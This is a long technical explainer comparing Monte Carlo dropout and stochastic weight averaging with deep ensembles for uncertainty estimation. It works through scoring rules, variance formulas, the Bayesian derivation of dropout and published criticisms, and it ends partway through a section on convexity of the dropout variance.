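# Monte Carlo dropout and stochastic weight averaging as cheap approximations to ensembles

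## What does an ensemble provide, and what must a cheap substitute reproduce?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Since the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, two training runs on the same data produce different networks, which are usually about equally accurate but make partly different mistakes. An ensemble averages the predictions of several such networks. The average tends to be more accurate than a typical network in the group, and the networks' predictions tend to be unreliable on inputs where they conflict. An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs.

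Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) are meant to get these benefits from one training run. MC dropout runs a single trained network many times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off, and averages the outputs. SWA averages the weights that a network passes through late in training, which gives only one network. An extension, SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), fits a Gaussian distribution to those weights and samples as many networks from it as the user wants. How well each method substitutes for a full ensemble depends on which of the ensemble's properties it reproduces.

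### The deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the deep ensemble method that later work uses as its reference point. They train M networks, called members, with the same design but separate random initial weights. Each member trains on the whole training set in its own shuffled order, and the ensemble averages the members' output probabilities. Their default is M = 5. They also included an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which helped on some datasets and did little on others.

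The ensemble members here differ only in their initial weights and the shuffling of their data. Older ensemble methods often add variety through bagging, which trains each member on its own random resample of the data. But a resample the size of the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

On ImageNet, a benchmark of roughly a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network got 22.2% of the test images wrong. Averaging two networks reduced the error to 20.5%, five to 19.1% and ten to 18.7%. In another experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on letters, which they could not classify correctly. A sensible predictor should spread its probability over the ten digits when shown a letter, and the deep ensemble did this more as networks were added. MC dropout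 also spread its probability more as it averaged more samples, but the improvement was much slower, and it still assigned some letters to a digit with near certainty.

These experiments test separate uses of an ensemble. Accuracy requires only the averaged prediction, but judging when to distrust that prediction requires looking at how much the members differ. A substitute can do well at one use and badly at the other. SWA is the extreme case, since it may improve accuracy but leaves no members to compare.

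Differences between the networks' predictions are a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Where the training data leave the answer open, separately trained networks can give different answers. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that this division is a modelling convention. The same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and which input features the model receives. With a sharper scan, for example, the smudged digit might no longer be ambiguous.

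### How researchers score predictions

Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability a predictor assigns to the correct class, averaged over test inputs. Papers usually report its negative, so lower is better. Lower is also better for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins of predictions with similar confidence. Out-of-distribution detection means separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones by an uncertainty score. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

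Log-likelihood and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means no predictor can expect a better score than one that reports the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day has almost no calibration error, even though the forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so a difference in ECE alone is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

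### The variance of an average

Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping, follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each member's prediction on some input has variance s² across random training runs, and that any two members' predictions have correlation r. The sum of M predictions then has M variance terms of size s² and M(M − 1) covariance terms of size rs². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

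s²[r + (1 − r)/M]

*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives this standard formula for ensembles in general, and *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), a paper on forecasting financial returns, notes that it also gives the variance of an equally weighted portfolio of assets. Adding a tenth bank's shares to a portfolio that already holds nine reduces the variance only slightly, because bank shares tend to move together.

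With M = 10 and r = 0.9, the average has 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 91% of a single member's variance. With r = 0.3, it has 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 37%. The term r does not shrink as M grows, so at r = 0.9 even an infinite ensemble has 90% of the variance, whereas two members at r = 0.3 have 65%. This is the main difficulty for low-compute methods such as MC dropout and SWAG, which can supply more members without extra training, because a larger M does not reduce r.

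Going from M members to M + 1 removes a further s²(1 − r)/(M(M + 1)), which shrinks quickly as M grows. The correlation r affects the total gain but not the fraction of it reached at each ensemble size. Whatever the value of r, two members should therefore give 56% of the ten-member gain, and five should give 89%. The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fit this closely. Their Brier score, reported in thousandths because they divide by the number of classes, fell from 0.317 for one network to 0.294 for two, 0.280 for five and 0.275 for ten. Two networks thus gave 55% of the ten-member gain, and five gave 88%.

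Averaging reduces only variance, so an error that every member makes remains at full size in the average. Lowering the correlation r between members can also make each member worse, and a substitute that gets its variety this way may gain nothing. Leo Breiman's result on random forests, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite, bounds the forest's error by a function of the trees' strength and the correlation between them. The same tradeoff exists for networks.

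*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) explains that, on any single input, the averaged prediction never has a worse log-likelihood or Brier score than its members have on average. The improvement in Brier score equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose that two members give the correct class of a two-class problem probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average to 0.82, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the variance summed over both classes. Averaging identical members would give no improvement. An ensemble can still score worse than its best member or one larger network, and Abe and colleagues doubt on other grounds that diversity explains the benefits of ensembles.

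### Measuring how much members differ

The simplest measure of prediction diversity is disagreement, the fraction of inputs on which two members predict different classes. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) uses it for most of its comparisons. Disagreement is easy to interpret, but it does not account for the probabilities the members predict.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) uses them. It rests on entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is: −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. The JSD is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Rearranged, this splits the total into two parts:

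entropy of the average = JSD + average entropy of the members

The JSD is commonly interpreted as epistemic uncertainty and the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit. The average is the same if both members give 0.5, so it can't distinguish the two cases. But in the first case each member has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves a JSD of 0.53 bits, while in the second each has an entropy of 1 bit and the JSD is zero. The distinction matters when choosing which examples to pay an expert to label. A label is likely to be informative where confident members conflict, and mostly wasted where all of them give the classes equal probability.

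Two members can disagree on the predicted class and still have a lower JSD than two members that agree. In a binary problem, members that give one class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 predict different classes but have a JSD of only 0.03 bits, while members at 0.9 and 0.6 predict the same class and have a JSD of 0.09 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar criticism, that the entropy split understates epistemic uncertainty when members give vague predictions that differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use "disagreement" in another sense, to mean M times the JSD.

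A more serious limitation, for any method that generates its own members, is that the split depends on which members go into it. If a method produces nearly identical members, the JSD will be close to zero on every input, and almost all the uncertainty will be assigned to the term that people read as noise in the data, however noisy the data are. A low JSD from MC dropout or SWAG is therefore ambiguous until one knows how much the method's members can differ.

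### Different weights, same function

It is easy to produce ensemble members with different weights, but this does not guarantee different predictions, because two networks can be far apart in weight space and still compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the output the same for every input. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis on combining trained networks, counts d! such rearrangements for a layer of width d, and the numbers multiply across layers. A single hidden layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent versions. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue other transformations of this kind. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, doubling the weights going into a unit and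 halving those coming out leaves the network's output unchanged.

BatchEnsemble, another substitute for an ensemble, illustrates the risk of having several members that together perform much like a single network. Its members share one large weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales that matrix with two small vectors of its own. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five members need 1.01 million weights, while a deep ensemble needs 5 million. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that BatchEnsemble closely matches a single network in accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection.

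Much of the literature describes differences between networks in terms of basins. Loosely, a basin is a region of weight space where the loss, the error that training minimises, is low. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) also require the loss to stay low along straight lines between points in the region. They specify straight lines because other researchers had found curved low-loss paths between practically any two trained networks, so allowing curves would put practically all trained networks in one basin. The usual test measures the loss along the straight line between two networks' weights. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its two ends, and two networks are in the same basin if the barrier is near zero.

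Networks that start from separate random weights normally have a barrier between them. *Model Merging* describes experiments by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showing that a single training run settles into one basin fairly early. Weights collected late in a run therefore tend to share a basin. Gillis and Trappenberg classify both MC dropout and SWAG as single-basin methods.

Whether two networks are in the same basin doesn't determine how much their predictions differ. Reordering a network's hidden units typically puts a barrier between it and the original, although both compute the same function. Rahim Entezari and colleagues have even conjectured that most separately trained networks would fall into one basin if their units were suitably reordered. Two networks in one basin have similar average loss, but they could still err on different inputs. Basins are a useful guide to where diversity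 might be found, but confirming it requires comparing the networks' predictions.

### What each method costs

The table uses M for the number of separately trained networks and S for the number of samples at prediction time. A pass is one run of a network on one input.

| Method | Training runs | Stored weights | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 set | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | M | M sets | M |
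| MC dropout | 1 | 1 set | S, each with a new dropout mask |
| SWA | 1 | 1 averaged set | 1 |
| SWAG | 1 | the mean weights and a description of their spread | S, each with newly sampled weights |

MC dropout and SWAG need less training and storage than an ensemble, but not necessarily less compute at prediction time. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a paper on medical decision support, notes that SWAG takes more compute to run as the number of weight samples grows. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) compares a deep ensemble of five networks with a version of MC dropout that learns its dropout rates during training. The ensemble needed five training runs, five stored networks and five passes per case, while MC dropout needed one training run, one stored network and twenty passes per case. A system that trains once and then makes predictions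 for years could therefore use more compute in total with one of these methods than with an ensemble.

Extra passes make the estimate of spread less noisy. Under idealised assumptions, Tangsali and colleagues put the relative error of the estimated standard deviation at about 16% for twenty passes and 35% for five ensemble members. However, more passes only give a steadier estimate of the spread across dropout masks. They do not correct a spread that is too small or that appears on the wrong inputs.

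Tangsali and colleagues' results show that a method can match a deep ensemble's accuracy without matching its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks only on fastback cars to predict air pressure and friction on the cars' surfaces. On new fastbacks, the relative error in pressure was 0.231 for a single network, 0.208 for the deep ensemble and 0.205 for MC dropout. On estate cars, whose rear shape is quite different, the error was 0.244 for MC dropout and 0.280 for the deep ensemble. (Dropout also changes how a network trains, so averaging may not account for all of its accuracy.) But when the spread of the predictions was used to tell estate cars from fastbacks, the deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.883 and MC dropout only 0.650. On notchbacks, which look more like fastbacks, both were close to guessing, at 0.562 and 0.451.

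This is one application and one form of dropout, and the notchback result shows that separately trained members can also fail to differ on unfamiliar inputs. Both methods depend on their members happening to respond differently where the training data give little guidance, since neither compares an input with those data. For MC dropout and SWAG, the question is whether members taken from one training run differ enough, and on the right inputs.

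## How does Monte Carlo dropout get many predictions from one network?

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, not to estimate uncertainty. A network overfits when it fits its training examples closely but does much worse on new ones. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout sets the output of each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) to zero with probability 0.5. The training step adjusts the weights of the remaining units, and the next example gets a new random mask. Because no unit can rely on any particular other unit being present, each tends to learn a feature that is useful in combination with many different units.

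On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout on the hidden units and a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

After training, users normally switch dropout off. All the units are then active, so at a dropout rate of 0.5 the next layer would receive about twice the input it received in training. Hinton and colleagues corrected for this by halving the outgoing weights. Current software often makes the correction during training instead. PyTorch's *Dropout* module, for example, divides the outputs of the kept units by the probability of keeping them, and leaves the outputs unchanged at prediction time. Either way, a network with standard dropout gives the same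 prediction each time it processes the same input.

### The procedure

MC dropout leaves dropout on after training. For each input, the user does the following:

1. Draw a new dropout mask for every layer that uses dropout.
2. Run the network with that mask and record its output.
3. Repeat until there are T outputs.
4. Take their mean as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty.

In classification, the mean is the average of the class probabilities over all passes. The user can measure the spread with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) or with the fraction of passes whose predicted class differs from the most common one.

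The extra passes may improve accuracy very little. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, found that on MNIST it took about 50 sampled masks to match the accuracy of a single pass with rescaled weights. Further samples improved the average slightly, by much less than one standard deviation. The main reason to run the passes is therefore to measure the spread of the predictions. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Running the passes in parallel saves time but not compute. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats their number as the method's computational bottleneck.

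### A case with four hidden units

Suppose a network's output is the sum of the contributions of four hidden units, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The dropout rate is 0.5, and dropout doubles the contributions of the kept units. A mask that keeps the first, third and fourth units gives 2 + 6 + 8 = 16, and one that keeps only the second gives 4. There are 2⁴ = 16 equally likely masks. The outputs range from 0 to 20, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 30, so the standard deviation is about 5.5.

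Standard dropout would also output 10. Here MC dropout leaves the prediction unchanged and adds only the variance, for which there is a simple formula. If q is the dropout rate and cᵢ is the contribution of unit i, then

variance = q/(1 − q) × Σ cᵢ²

At q = 0.5 the variance is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30. At q = 0.1 it is 3.3, although the prediction is still 10. If forty units contributed 0.25 each, the total would still be 10, but the variance at q = 0.5 would be 2.5. The spread depends on the dropout rate and on how the network divides its output among its units. The training data affect the spread through the weights, and through the rate if someone tunes it. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) write in *Concrete Dropout* that the rate and the weights together determine the size of a whole network's epistemic uncertainty.

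The two predictions can differ when another nonlinear layer follows. Suppose a ReLU unit subtracts 10 from the sum and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Standard dropout then gives 0, but the unit's average output over the 16 masks is 2.25, because some masks give sums above 10 and none can give a negative output.

### The Bayesian derivation

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) use Bayesian statistics to argue that this variance measures what a network doesn't know. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights, the prior, and updates it on the training data to get the posterior. The prediction is then an average over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. This calculation is intractable for a neural network, so they replace the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample.

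Gal and Ghahramani begin with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its covariance function specifies how strongly a function's values at two inputs vary together. They choose one that averages over infinitely many random hidden units. Approximating this average with K random units turns the Gaussian process into a network with K hidden units and random weights, and stacking several such processes gives a deep network. They then need to approximate the posterior over the network's weight matrices, which they write together as ω.

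For the approximating distribution, q(ω), they take each weight matrix to be

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ)

where Mᵢ is a fixed matrix that training adjusts, and each entry of zᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. (Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, whereas in PyTorch the same letter is the probability of dropping it.) A zero in zᵢ wipes out a column of the matrix, which has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds that column. Drawing weights from q(ω) is therefore the same operation as drawing a dropout mask.

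The next step is to choose the matrices Mᵢ so that q(ω) is as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising the divergence from the posterior is equivalent to minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

where X and Y are the training inputs and outputs and p(ω) is the prior. The first term is small when networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second when q stays close to the prior.

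Both terms turn into familiar parts of dropout training. Gal and Ghahramani estimate the first with one random draw of the weights per training example, which gives the ordinary loss on that example under one random mask. The second becomes approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, (p l²/2)‖Mᵢ‖² for each layer, plus a similar penalty on the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. The length-scale l is part of the prior, and a small l allows larger weights and faster-varying functions. Most networks already train with a penalty of this kind, known as weight decay. Dividing by the number of training examples N and by the precision τ, which is 1 over the variance of the noise in the outputs, gives

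(1/N) Σₙ −log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ)/τ + Σᵢ (p l²/(2Nτ)) ‖Mᵢ‖² + bias terms

This is the usual dropout loss with a weight-decay coefficient of λ = p l²/(2Nτ).

The penalty is the least exact part of the derivation. Under q, each column of weights is either its learned value or zero, so the KL divergence between q and a smooth prior is infinite. In the separate appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) replace these two values with very narrow Gaussians and assume a large number of hidden units. The divergence still grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow, but the part that grows doesn't depend on the learned weights, so it has no effect on training.

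For a new input, the variance of the prediction is then approximately

1/τ + the sample variance of the T passes

The first part stands for noise in the data and is the same for every input. Only the second can be larger on some inputs than on others. Rearranging the expression for λ gives the precision:

τ = p l²/(2Nλ)

With p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 450 and λ = 0.001, the precision and the noise variance are both 1. Doubling the weight decay λ halves the precision, which doubles the assumed noise variance. Doubling the number of examples N without changing λ has the same effect, which makes little sense if the new data are no noisier than the old. A user who adds data can avoid this by reducing λ by the same factor that N grows, which keeps the precision constant.

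Gal and Ghahramani claimed that the method requires no change to the network or its training. Anyone with a network already trained with dropout could get uncertainty estimates by running more passes. The derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer, but practitioners often used it only near the end of a network. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani interpret such a network as Bayesian in the layers with dropout and as having single fixed estimates of the weights in the other layers.

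### What the original experiments found

Gal and Ghahramani tested extrapolation on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, at dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2, and used them to predict how the series would continue. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. At a point far beyond the data, standard dropout predicted a clearly wrong value with high confidence. MC dropout was also wrong there, but with ReLU units the spread of its predictions had grown, as had the spread of a Gaussian process fitted for comparison. The plots used 1,000 passes, though ten were enough for a reasonable estimate.

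With tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the spread stayed bounded however far the input was from the data. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to the different covariance functions that correspond to the two kinds of unit. A more direct explanation, suggested by the four-unit formula, is that ReLU outputs can keep growing as the input moves away from the data, and the squares of the contributions grow with them. The uncertainty may therefore increase as much because of the choice of unit as because of the lack of data. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found that Bayesian models showed higher uncertainty between and beyond the training data, but MC dropout did not.

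The tanh networks also gave a result that supports the Bayesian argument. Those with a dropout rate of 0.2 started with a larger spread than those with 0.1, but by the end of training the two spreads were almost indistinguishable. In a single layer with unchanged weights, the higher rate would make the variance 2.25 times as large, so training had apparently adjusted the weights to compensate, as one would expect if both networks were approximating the same posterior. In a companion test on gaps in a record of solar irradiance, the spread increased inside the gaps. According to the appendix, however, the model was still overconfident, and methods of this type generally underestimate uncertainty.

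Gal and Ghahramani compared MC dropout with two methods designed for Bayesian networks, an earlier variational method (VI) and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), on ten regression datasets, using small networks with 50 hidden units. MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Its root-mean-square error was the lowest or tied for lowest on all but the yacht hydrodynamics dataset. Some of the differences were small. On Boston house prices, for example, the error was 2.97 for MC dropout and 3.01 for PBP, with standard errors of almost 0.2.

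These figures understate what MC dropout could do, because Gal and Ghahramani kept training short to match PBP's running time. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) trained the networks to convergence. In another variant, they also tuned the dropout rate and the precision by grid search. The table gives root-mean-square errors on four of the datasets. The networks in the last two columns were trained for longer than VI and PBP, so the comparison with those methods isn't fair.

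| Dataset | VI | PBP | MC dropout, short training | MC dropout, converged | MC dropout, converged and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| Energy Efficiency | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Protein Structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that several newer methods had appeared to outperform MC dropout because the comparisons used short training runs. They judged that, with equal training, MC dropout was better than three of the four methods they examined and a close second to the other.

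The regression scores are weak evidence about the spread across masks. The log-likelihood depends on the whole predicted variance, including the constant 1/τ, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned for log-likelihood on held-out data. Their dropout rates were 0.05 and 0.005. At 0.005, about 78% of masks leave all 50 hidden units on, so most passes are nearly identical and the constant probably accounts for most of the variance.

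To demonstrate the method on classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer only. They then rotated a single image of a 1 in steps and ran 100 passes on each of the 12 rotated images. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Around the change from 1 to 5, the scores for different digits overlapped across dropout masks, and the probability of a 5 could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A system could pass images with such a spread to a person. The experiment did not measure how often a large spread accompanied an error.

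The last experiment used the masks to guide exploration. A simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones, while a network estimated the value of each action. The usual rule, epsilon-greedy, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise takes a random one. Gal and Ghahramani replaced it with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of estimates and takes the best action under it. With dropout, drawing a set takes only one pass with a new mask. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while the epsilon-greedy agent took 175. The dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to its continued exploration. The agents differed in both network and exploration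 rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

### A posterior or an ensemble?

Dropout's inventors already had another interpretation, in which each mask defines a smaller network. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ of these subnetworks, all sharing one set of weights, and Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout as training them all at once. Standard dropout approximates their average prediction in a single pass, while MC dropout samples from them.

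Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, tested how well a single pass through the rescaled network approximates the geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions. They used networks with 20 hidden units, small enough to run all 2²⁰ masks (about a million) on each test input. On seven tasks, the rescaled network's error rate did not differ significantly from that of the exact geometric mean. MC dropout estimates the arithmetic mean instead, and its error rate never differed from the geometric mean's by more than 0.75 percentage points.

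Sharing weights makes this collection very different from a deep ensemble. In a large network, most subnetworks are never trained directly and work only because they share weights with those that are. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says dropout is not a true ensemble average because the subnetworks share parameters. To test the effect of sharing, Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, each with its own fixed mask and its own resample of the data. Averaging all 360 gave an error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. Sharing therefore seems to improve the subnetworks as well as reduce the computation they need. The comparison favours dropout somewhat, since the separate networks used settings chosen for dropout, and resampling the data can harm neural networks. But it implies that much of dropout's accuracy comes from how it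 trains the weights, a benefit that standard dropout gets without averaging over passes.

The computation is the same under both interpretations, but the members represent different things. A full Bayesian average gives more weight to networks that fit the data better. With a fixed dropout rate, each mask's probability doesn't depend on the data, and at a rate of 0.5 every subnetwork has equal weight. Srivastava and colleagues call the Bayesian weighting more correct. On a small genetics dataset, a Bayesian network scored 623 bits, dropout 567 and an ordinary network 440, where higher is better.

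Even at a fixed dropout rate, q(ω) depends on the training data through the learned weights. This somewhat weakens the argument of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who find the ensemble interpretation more plausible when the rate isn't tuned to the data, since any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the data. The tanh networks on the carbon dioxide series suggest that the weights can compensate for the rate, but the need for accurate predictions limits how far they can adjust. As Gal and colleagues point out, a network with a fixed rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and it can't shrink them to zero and still fit the data.

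Their solution, concrete dropout, learns the rate along with the weights. An on-or-off mask provides no gradient with respect to the rate, so during training they replace it with a continuous one whose values mostly lie near 0 or 1. They also restore a term of the KL divergence that can be left out of ordinary dropout because it is constant when the rate is fixed. This term pushes the rate towards 0.5, while the fit to the data pushes it towards zero, more strongly with more examples. On artificial data from a noisy straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The spread of predictions across masks also shrank, as epistemic uncertainty should with more data.

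## Does the spread across dropout masks show what the network does not know?

A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate and be larger where the training data are sparse. Several researchers have argued that the spread of predictions across dropout masks does neither reliably. Concrete dropout addresses part of the criticism by learning the dropout rate, but Gal and colleagues observed in 2017 that the vast majority of vision networks used a fixed rate of 0.5.

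### More data and the same spread

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating a dataset doesn't change the distribution of dropout predictions if the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights are fixed. Training minimises the average loss over the examples plus the penalty. Copying every example doesn't change that average, so the same weights minimise the total. With the same random masks, those weights give the same spread whether the dataset contains each measurement once or a thousand times.

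Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, since real datasets don't grow by copying. But a simple case from their appendix shows the same problem with new data. Suppose that a network has to estimate a quantity from noisy measurements whose average is 1. Its output is the sum of K units, each of which contributes a weight w if the mask keeps it and nothing otherwise. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the output has a mean of 0.5Kw and a variance of 0.25Kw². Apart from a constant for the noise, the expected squared error is

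(0.5Kw − 1)² + 0.25Kw²

which is smallest at

w = 1/(0.5K + 0.5)

With ten units, the output then has a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.29. With 100 units, the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.10. This spread doesn't depend on the number of measurements. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average falls from 0.32 with ten measurements to 0.03 with 1,000, but the ten-unit network's spread stays at 0.29. Adding units would reduce the spread without adding information about the quantity.

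A spread that doesn't shrink can lead to bad decisions. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. The agent uses Thompson sampling, with a new dropout mask for each play. Occasionally a mask switches off every unit that contributes to the better machine's estimate, and the agent then has at least an even chance of playing the worse machine. With ten such units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the agent plays the worse machine on average at least once in 2,048 plays, however long it has been playing. Its total losses grow in proportion to the number of plays. With a more reasonable approximation to the posterior, they would grow only logarithmically.

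The same researchers tested dropout on tasks where an agent gets a reward only after a long series of correct moves. Even after they tuned the dropout rate and how often the agent drew a new mask, dropout did not scale to long series. The only method that scaled was an ensemble in which each member trained on its own random part of the data and had a fixed random function added to its output. Exploration of this kind requires more than a spread that shrinks with data, so the result is only indirect evidence about the lemma.

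One reply to the lemma is that the Bayesian derivation of MC dropout rules out a fixed penalty. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that for a fixed prior the weight decay must decrease as the dataset grows. Duplicating the data would then change the trained weights. In the example above, however, it would change the spread in the wrong direction. With a weight decay of 1/N, where N is the number of measurements, the best weight becomes

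w = 1/(0.5K + 0.5 + 2/N)

For ten units, the standard deviation is 0.21 with one measurement, 0.28 with ten and 0.29 with 1,000. Less weight decay allows larger weights, which give a larger spread. The ratio of the spread to the mean is 1/√K throughout.

Learning the dropout rate is a better repair. Gal and colleagues, who thank Osband for discussions that led to concrete dropout, describe the behaviour of a model with a fixed rate as a degeneracy. In the ten-unit example, their objective can be minimised by hand if the noise has a variance of 1 and the weight penalty is negligible:

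| Measurements | Learned dropout rate | Spread across masks | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

The spread now shrinks, but not at the same rate as the standard error. It is almost twice the standard error at 100 measurements and below it at 1,000. At 10,000 measurements, the spread would be practically zero, while the standard error would still be 0.01. Osband and colleagues note more generally that concrete dropout has no guarantee on how fast it converges or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference.

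In larger networks trained on MNIST, the learned dropout rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in the third hidden layer and the output layer changed relatively little. Gal and colleagues also used concrete dropout in an agent that learned to balance a pendulum on a cart. The agent's uncertainty on held-out data decreased as it gathered experience, but its total reward only matched that of an agent with a fixed dropout rate of 0.1.

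The lemma still allows a real network's spread to shrink at a fixed dropout rate, because new examples change the weights. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) retrained networks on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of MC dropout fell consistently as the training set grew. It stayed fairly stable when they randomly changed training labels, which adds noise but leaves the images unchanged. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave in both of these ways. But a measure based on the variance of the networks' raw class scores did not fall consistently with more data. The two measures may differ because better-trained classifiers give probabilities closer to 0 and 1, where variation in the raw scores has little effect on the JSD.

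In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied the network's width and the amount of data, using two hidden layers, a dropout rate of 0.5 and 30 passes. On MNIST, the JSD fell with more data. It also fell with wider networks, as the sums of ten and 100 units would suggest. On CIFAR-10, the JSD did not change steadily in either direction. It was low for wide networks trained on few photographs, where they expected it to be highest. For these networks, photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, had an even lower average JSD than ordinary test photographs.

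Ensembles of ten separately trained networks showed much the same pattern, so dropout can't be the only cause. Osband and colleagues give a simple example of how a deep ensemble can fail. They fitted an ensemble to eleven points along a line, ten with a value of 0 and the last with 5. Its members fitted the points exactly and agreed almost everywhere else, including far from the data.

### Between two clusters of data

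Foong and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs, the variance across masks is a convex function of the input. On the straight line between any two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the ends. So if the variance is low at two clusters of data, it must also be low everywhere between them.

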